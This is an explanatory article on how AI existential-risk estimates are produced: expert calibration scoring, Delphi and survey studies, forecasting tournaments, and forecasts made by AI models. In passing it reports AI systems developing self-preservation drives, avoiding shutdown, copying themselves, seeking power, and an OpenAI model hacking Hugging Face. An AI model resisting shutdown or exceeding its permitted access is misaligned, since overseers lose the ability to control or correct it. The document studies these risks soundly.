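For each question, an expert usually gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should land in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for measuring the mismatch:

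T = 2N · Σ s_k · ln(s_k / p_k)

Here N is the number of test questions, s_k is the share of true values that landed in bin k, and p_k is the share that should have landed there. T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst looks it up in a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

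Suppose two experts answer ten test questions.

| | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value below the range | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| In the lower half | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| In the upper half | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the range | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.002 |

Expert B should have been surprised about once and was surprised six times.

An expert could avoid surprises by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which measures how concentrated the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all the plausible values. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and informativeness scores. Even if expert B scores twice as high on informativeness, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide, B gets about 1/230 of A's weight. The analyst may also give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls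 below a chosen cut-off.

The model then averages the experts' whole distributions rather than the ends of their ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, illustrate the reason with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider almost impossible. Averaging the distributions keeps some probability in each expert's range.

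In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The average of their median estimates was 533, but the correct number was 200, and the median of their combined distribution was close to that with or without performance weights. Across 570 such forecasts, the error from averaging the experts' medians was typically 1.46 times as large as the error from taking the median of an equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as the error from taking the median of a performance-weighted one. Much of the benefit therefore comes from asking experts for ranges and combining these into one distribution, even without weighting the experts by performance.

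### The evidence for grading experts

The early evidence for performance weights was weaker than it looked. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the comparison used the model's own scoring formula and the same questions that had set the weights. Both choices tend to favor Cooke's weights.

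Cooke and colleagues dealt with the second problem by testing the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. They used 49 studies conducted after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. For each study they set the weights on 80% of the questions, scored the result on the rest, and repeated this for different splits. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than one in five million.

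Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally because it produced narrower ranges. Its average calibration score on the held-out questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54, so equal weights were slightly safer for someone worried mainly about overconfidence. The advantage of performance weights was larger when one expert stood out. Where the method gave all the weight to one person, its combined score was typically twice that of equal weights, compared with 1.4 times elsewhere.

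Cooke and colleagues tested whether the best experts were simply lucky by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If skill didn't matter, the shuffled panels should show differences between members as large as those in the real panels. They clearly did not, so some experts really are better at this than others. Cooke has also written in the magazine Resources that good forecasting doesn't go with citations or status, which is a problem for anyone who picks a panel by reputation.

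The remaining dispute is mostly about the scoring. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) graded several methods by a different standard, the logarithm of the probability that each gave to the true answer. The paper's own method, which treats experts' answers as evidence in a Bayesian calculation, beat Cooke's in most cases, though this was its narrowest win. Critics also say that the calibration score isn't a *proper* scoring rule, under which experts do best by reporting what they believe. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024), Nane and Cooke reply that it meets the corresponding standard for sets of answers, but they concede that a rival score gives competitive results.

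Calleo raises the more serious problem that test questions are often related. Suppose all ten are about food prices in one year, and a war pushes every price up. A perfectly calibrated expert will then underestimate most of them, and the formula will count one surprise as many separate errors. In simulations with related questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts received scores that only 5% should have. In three real studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though that result depends on the model of how the questions are related.

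Experts also tend to err in the same direction. For a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Nane and Cooke recorded the percentile of each expert's distribution at which the true value fell. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts less than 2%. On two of the questions, the true value fell on average at about the 94th percentile. This measure can miss experts whose ranges are too narrow, because their high and low misses cancel, so the result doesn't refute performance weighting. But weighting can't correct an error that every expert on the panel makes.

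So grading experts probably helps when good test questions exist, and a panel with one excellent member gains most.

### Who could qualify to judge extinction

For food prices, the test questions covered the same subject as the real ones. Nobody can write such questions about human extinction, so an analyst would have to use questions on related subjects, such as future AI test scores, losses from AI-enabled crime or how quickly governments pass safety laws.

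A good result on these would be some evidence of an expert's skill, mainly at judging the first of Carlsmith's six steps, whether dangerous systems become possible in time. It would be much weaker evidence of skill at judging whether such systems would seek power or whether people could stop them, because an expert could predict chip production very well and have no insight into either question.

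Calleo's problem would also be severe here because so many questions about AI depend on the overall pace of progress. If progress is faster than expected, careful experts may err in the same direction on nearly all of them. Adding more questions wouldn't help much. Calleo calculates that if every pair of test questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in this sense, even an unlimited number of them is worth no more than about 15 independent questions.

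Granger Morgan, an engineer with long experience of elicitations on climate and energy, argued in 2014 that analysts should not use expert elicitation where nobody has knowledge that supports predictions, even if people know a lot about the subject's current state. He also warned against using it as a cheap substitute for research. In his view, it makes sense only if the best available studies will still leave too much unknown when somebody has to decide.

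Estimates of AI risk meet the second condition fairly easily, since companies and governments are making decisions now. Whether they meet the first depends on the input. Security specialists know a good deal about how criminals break into computers and what it costs their victims. It is much less clear that anyone can predict how a struggle for control between people and far more capable machines would go.

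### From AI test scores to cyber losses

The most careful attempt to apply elicitation to AI risk is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which connects an AI system's scores on standard tests to the harm it might help people do. Murray and colleagues choose specific scenarios, break each into measurable parts, and estimate the harm without AI. They then choose test scores that could indicate how much AI helps attackers, and use a version of the IDEA protocol to ask experts how each part would change at a given score. They combine the answers by simulation.

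For cyberattacks, the parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. In a made-up example, 100 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $3 million, so the expected loss is $30 million a year. Experts might then judge that with an AI system able to solve hacking tasks of a certain difficulty, each group would make 8 attempts and 3% would succeed, which would raise the expected loss to $72 million. Once experts have answered for several levels of difficulty, anyone can test a new AI system and get an estimate without assembling the panel again.

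A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine such models. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of them in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. In seven of the nine, expected harm was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI.

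The human experts' estimates varied far more for the numbers of attackers and attempts and for damage than for probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Collecting more estimates may not solve this. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that some of experts' single-number forecasts are so far off that the average may never stabilize.

Disagreement about how much AI would help also grew as the hacking tasks got harder. The panel was therefore least reliable about the most capable systems, which matter most for existential risk. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but they often predicted smaller increases in the other quantities and were more certain of their answers. Their greater certainty is no reason to prefer them, and their agreement with the human experts adds little evidence, because a language model has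 probably learned from much of the same writing as the experts.

Murray and colleagues publish their estimates to help experts find out where they disagree, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Their method has two advantages over a bare p(doom). Much of the baseline comes from records of past attacks, so the experts mostly have to judge how much AI changes it. The results can also be corrected. If a model predicts that losses will rise tenfold and recorded losses don't change, researchers can look for the mistake.

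The methodology paper says the approach should extend to biological weapons and to loss of control over AI. There are no past cases of loss of control to start from, so experts would have to estimate the baseline as well as the change from it.

### The 272-expert study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much broader Delphi study in three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk, and 214 completed every round. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. After each round they saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

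The experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments take no new measures against them. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" measures, both estimates fell to 12%. Five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or higher.

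These figures refer to much milder events than Hubinger's 10% does, though they sound far worse. The study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it reaches the top level on any of ten scales. Those top levels include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, and "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy". An expert could therefore give a high figure for the concentration of power without expecting anyone to die. A million deaths is also less than 1/800 of the toll that the main forecasting studies count as a global catastrophe.

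The 24 figures also can't be combined into an overall risk, because the categories overlap and one bad event could count under several. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't work for overlapping categories. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the figures this way and did not ask for a combined figure.

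The panel was partly self-selected. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants came through a public form or targeted outreach. Participants then chose which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. People who spend their careers on a danger may understand it better, but they may also have chosen the work because the danger already worried them. This problem also affects the ranking, since different people rated different risks.

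Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that their panelists were risk specialists without proven forecasting records. Superforecasters, who are generalists with such records, often give much lower figures for extreme outcomes. The study used anonymity, feedback and revision, as a good elicitation does, but it didn't define exactly what the experts were estimating. Each expert may have pictured a different event, so three rounds of discussion can't show whether they agree. The results are better evidence of what AI risk specialists worry about than of how likely a disaster is.

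### Polling the people who build AI

The best-known figures from AI researchers are now three years old and come from an ordinary survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Either number can be cited as what AI researchers think, but the answers varied too widely for either to describe a common view.

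The answers also depended on the wording. Another group was asked a narrower question, about human *inability to control* AI systems causing the same outcome. Their median was higher, at 10%, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Each person answered only one version, so the inconsistency is between the two groups rather than within any one person's answers.

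The format of the question also affected the answers. In a separate question, respondents assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and divided 100% among five outcomes. They again gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5%, but a mean of only 9%. If anything, the figure should have been higher, because this category is broader than extinction and disempowerment and respondents were already assuming powerful AI. People seem to give disaster a smaller probability when they also have to assign probabilities to the alternatives.

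Questions about timing had a similar problem. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116, even though the two achievements are nearly the same.

Only 15% of the people contacted took part. Grace and colleagues had kept the invitation vague and offered payment so that it wouldn't attract only people with strong views, and they found no sign of a large bias. About 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. This makes it less likely that activists drove the result, but it also means that most respondents were experts in building AI who were giving a fairly quick opinion on a subject outside their expertise.

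The survey shows that worry about extinction extended beyond a fringe in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The survey is much weaker evidence that the actual chance was 5% or 16%.

### Why experts disagree

When experts' answers range from 0% to 70%, it matters whether the high and low groups know different facts, mean different things or see the world differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to investigate this and found that their answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to act as agents and develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

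Field suggests much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Sixty-three percent of respondents knew little or nothing about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

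The survey included a small experiment that counts against the knowledge explanation. Most participants read a short warning about advanced technology, and the rest read an ordinary news article about AI. Their views hardly changed, and Field found no clear difference between the passages' effects. This was a weak test, since the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached that part of the survey. Still, if ignorance of the arguments were the main cause, one would expect reading an argument to have some visible effect.

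Differing definitions explain part of the spread in p(doom) figures generally, but probably not most of the disagreement among Field's respondents. Field gave them all the same definition of advanced AI (better at scientific research than the best human scientists), and they still split over whether people could simply turn it off, which is a disagreement about what such systems would be like.

Outlook therefore seems the best explanation of the three, though the evidence is limited. About 10% of those invited replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field also measured agreement with statements, not probabilities, so the results can't show how much each cause adds to the spread in p(doom).

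If outlook is the main cause, more discussion won't bring the experts' estimates closer, because they have mostly heard the arguments and weigh them differently. Averaging the two clusters' answers would give a usable number to an outsider who trusts both equally, as with the optimistic and pessimistic advisers earlier, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Knowing what the clusters disagree about is more useful than knowing their average.

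### What elicitation can repair

The sceptics' third premise, that no method repairs the inputs, is too strong. Elicitation can replace a vague question with a precise one, widen ranges that are too narrow and stop junior experts from deferring to senior ones. It also produces a written record of reasons that critics can challenge. Where good test questions exist, it can show whose judgment deserves more weight. For inputs such as the damage from AI-assisted cybercrime, these changes improve the estimates, and later data can show by how much.

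Elicitation can't supply evidence that the experts lack. Two of Carlsmith's steps, whether power-seeking systems will be hard to avoid and whether people could stop them, depend largely on such evidence. A larger panel doesn't help much, because its members have read the same papers and watched the same systems. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.25, the average of 272 experts is only about as reliable as the average of four independent ones, and adding another thousand would not raise that number above four. A single experiment that revealed something new about how capable systems behave could be more useful than all the extra opinions.

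## What forecasting tournaments and panels show about AI risk estimates

Unlike an ordinary elicitation, a forecasting tournament includes some questions that resolve within a few years, so the organisers can compare the answers with what happened. This can show how well people who estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 predict nearer events, and whether the more accurate forecasters give higher or lower estimates of that risk, but it can't reveal the risk itself.

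### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on this subject, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other dangers, or superforecasters, who had earned their good records on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. There must have been 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI. Some sources swap the two numbers, including *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023).

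The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's summary before giving a final answer. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded people for predicting one another's answers.

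The two groups ended far apart, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion that follows it. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

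The institute observes that the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio between their extinction forecasts was almost the same for both risks, about eight for AI and seven for nuclear war. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear weapons. So part of the gap over AI probably exists because some people expect extreme events more readily than others, whatever they know or believe about AI.

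Answers also varied widely within each group. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate for extinction from AI was 100 billion times the lowest. Much of that range consists of very small numbers, and hardly anyone has practice telling a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-trillion event.

In a side survey of the public, answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage, and 1 in 30 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events. One of the institute's employees thought the wording would affect superforecasters and experts much less, since they are more used to probabilities or already had considered views. That is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it, and even a thousandth of the effect would be far larger than the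 gap between the two groups' estimates.

Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. They report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. The overestimates are harder to explain without this bias than the forecasts are. Participants would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones if they thought AI becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable than people.

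Participants' recollections suggest more mundane reasons. They argued in written comment threads, in teams of about a dozen people, most of them using anonymous usernames. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply, and another wished for video calls. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts weren't a typical sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about human extinction is common in that movement, which might have raised the experts' estimates. But their 3% doesn't look inflated next to the results of a survey by Grace and colleagues a year later. The AI researchers in that survey, most of whom had thought little about the subject, gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power.

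### The first 38 answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
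| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times as much probability. If the results were independent, those ratios would multiply, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the same general improvement in language models, so it's safer to count them as one surprise, which favours the experts' view by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

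A reader who trusted both groups equally in 2022 would have put the chance of extinction from AI at about 1.7%, the average of 3% and 0.38%. Giving the experts two to four times as much weight raises the estimate to between 2.1% and 2.5%. So even if the experts proved clearly better at forecasting test scores, the estimate would rise by less than one percentage point, and that increase is justified only if people who forecast test scores well are also more reliable about extinction.

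The results on climate technology give reason to doubt that it does. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate only where change came quickly.

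Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them around the bottom 3% of the tournament.

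Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts did better than two simple rules, which were to forecast no change or to extend the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

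The simple rules can't usefully estimate the risk of human extinction. A rule that forecasts no change would put the probability at zero every year and would be right every year until extinction happened. There is also no trend to extrapolate.

The institute compared participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of various long-term risks, hoping to learn whose long-range estimates to trust, but all the correlations were close to zero. There may be no connection, or 38 questions may be too few to separate skilled participants from lucky ones. Either way, nobody can yet tell from this tournament whether the best forecasters think the risk is high or low.

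The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%, but only five of the experts answered.

A survey that the institute ran just after the tournament gives reason for caution about the superforecasters' other figures. Their median chance that the world economy would, in some year before 2070, grow to more than 15% above its previous peak was 3.8%, but their median for the same event before 2100 was 3%. An event can't be less likely by a later date, so at least some of the forecasters contradicted themselves. Hadshar also points out that there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates.

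### Forecasts of AI progress since 2024

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd estimates that what the company heads expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

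Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 94% by September 2026. The largest error concerned original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

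Some forecasts were accurate. Most people correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd thinks his own forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median answers in a survey about the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points.

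These results are more consistent than the two titles suggest, because FrontierMath forecasts were good about a year ahead and poor at longer range. One reason Todd gives is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he had assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. That misjudgment would push every AI forecast in the same direction, just as shared surprises distorted Calleo's calibration scores. Todd's long list of underestimates is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests.

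This evidence bears mainly on the first step in a chain like Carlsmith's, which is whether dangerous systems become possible within the forecast period. Someone who put a low probability on catastrophe because they expected slow progress should now raise it. But that expectation may not have been the main reason for the low estimates.

### Why two groups barely moved

In April and May 2023, the institute used a smaller group, which discussed only AI, to look for the main reason for the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

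The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An outcome counted if humanity went extinct, or if, for at least a million years, its population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes a world in which billions of people live on comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI.

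The worried group's median started at 25% and the sceptics' at 0.10%. After eight weeks, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and both the initial and final figures circulate. The discussion accounted for little of even the small change in medians. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

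Neither a lack of effort nor disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming explains the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the worried group gave 88%.

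The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond to the danger.

The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. So the sceptics weren't confident that AI would turn out well, but they expected any trouble to come much later and to stop well short of extinction.

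Much of the project went into finding *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about 2100. Of the cruxes found, the best for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

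Arithmetic limits how much anyone can expect to learn from one question, even the best crux from eight weeks of work. Suppose a worried person's estimate is 25%, and some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, the estimate would fall to 6.2%. In the other 80% of cases, the estimate would have to rise slightly, to 29.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that at least half the people in each group had a question about as informative as this one, or more so.

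The worried participants would also learn most from the progress of research on controlling AI, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from AI visibly seeking power. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said real demonstrations would change their views. An OpenAI model's hacking of Hugging Face in 2026 is at least close to that kind of evidence, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

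Rosenberg and colleagues saw two starting points behind these differences. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that when humans arrived on a continent, many of its large animals died out. Both observations are true, and a few years of AI test scores can't show which is the better guide. Field similarly found that disagreement among AI experts seemed to depend more on outlook than on knowledge.

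### Current figures from an expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public at regular intervals. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a survey, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026, about an AI-caused global catastrophe (more than 10% of people dead). The experts also gave forecasts for two scenarios. By 2030, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The last column of the table gives forecasts by AI models, which the institute collected in September.

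| AI-caused global catastrophe | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress | Experts, overall | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 12.3% |

Rapid progress makes the risk by 2050 or 2100 about five times as high as slow progress does, and the risk by 2030 about 12 times as high. Someone who accepts the panel's judgment can use these figures to estimate how much recent surprises should matter. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, an overall risk of 2% by 2050 would imply a one-in-four chance of rapid progress. Raising that chance to one in two would raise the overall risk to 3%, and certainty of rapid progress would raise it to 5%. This is only a rough guide, because it treats the medians as if one person had given them all. Todd's evidence could therefore justify doubling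 the panel's estimate for 2050 but not multiplying it by ten.

The median expert attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the scenario with rapid AI progress, and about 30% in the scenario with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one.

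Both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel think smaller AI disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In 2022 the two groups were also closer on global catastrophe than on extinction, which suggests that they differ mainly about how severe a disaster would become.

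The panel's experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, half of what the experts in the 2022 tournament gave, despite four years of unexpectedly fast AI progress between the two surveys. The surveys asked different people slightly different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried, but it does show how much the estimate depends on who is on the panel.

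### Asking AI models

The forecasts in the table's last column come from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a system introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AIRO takes the median of probability estimates from several of the most capable AI models. At its launch in September, it used four: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web and reads sources before answering, and that the system runs every week.

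The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because AI models have become good forecasters. In July 2026, one matched superforecasters on the institute's own set of test questions. That is a strong reason to take forecasts about the next year or two seriously, but a weaker one for forecasts about 2050. The institute's tournament found no link between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range estimates, and there is no obvious reason to expect one among language models.

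AIRO is better suited to tracking changes. Human panels meet rarely and get tired, while AIRO can produce estimates for hundreds of questions every week in the same way. If its estimate for 2030 doubled after some incident, the increase would be informative even if nobody trusted the estimate itself. But new model versions replace old ones, so a change in the estimate may come from a change in the models making the forecasts.

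In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the psychologist Julian Kauk (2026) put the question from the survey by Grace and colleagues, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers in November. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' estimates varied much less than those of the 1,321 human researchers, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points compared with 23.0.

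Part of that difference comes from the method. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which reduces random variation, while each researcher answered only once. Nearly half the variation in the models' single answers was random. Without the averaging, the models' spread would be roughly 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the human figure.

The 241 answers shouldn't be treated as independent measurements, which would put the risk between 9.6% and 10.8%. The models have learned from much of the same text, including articles about the survey that Kauk used, and developers train them to answer in similar ways. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

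Some of Kauk's results don't look like simple copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer hardly changed their best guess but gave a higher upper limit. The stronger models' estimates may reflect insight into systems like themselves, more exposure to writing by people who worry about AI, or both, though price is only a rough measure of ability. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones without giving higher estimates, which could result from better knowledge or more shared training text.

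Kauk proposes a test that could separate these explanations: train models on text without any published estimates and see whether they still answer 10%. Until someone runs it, the agreement of 241 models adds very little evidence beyond the human writing they learned from. The agreement of four models in AIRO should count for little more, since they come from two companies and can look up the same published forecasts, including those of the institute's panel.

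### Whether precise numbers are worth giving

There is good evidence from at least one field against responding to so much disagreement by replacing numbers with phrases like "unlikely" or "a serious possibility". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. The questions concerned single events, such as whether a leader would fall or a treaty would pass, and critics had long said that exact probabilities were meaningless for such events.

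Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts to match the categories people use in words, then compared their accuracy with that of the originals. American intelligence analysts, for example, use "likely" for anything from 55% to 80%, so a forecaster's 57% and 78% would both become 68%. If events the forecaster rates at 57% really do happen less often than those rated at 78%, rounding makes both forecasts less accurate. The study found that rounding consistently reduced accuracy, most of all for the most skilled forecasters. The loss didn't depend on very high or low probabilities or on questions that were about to close.

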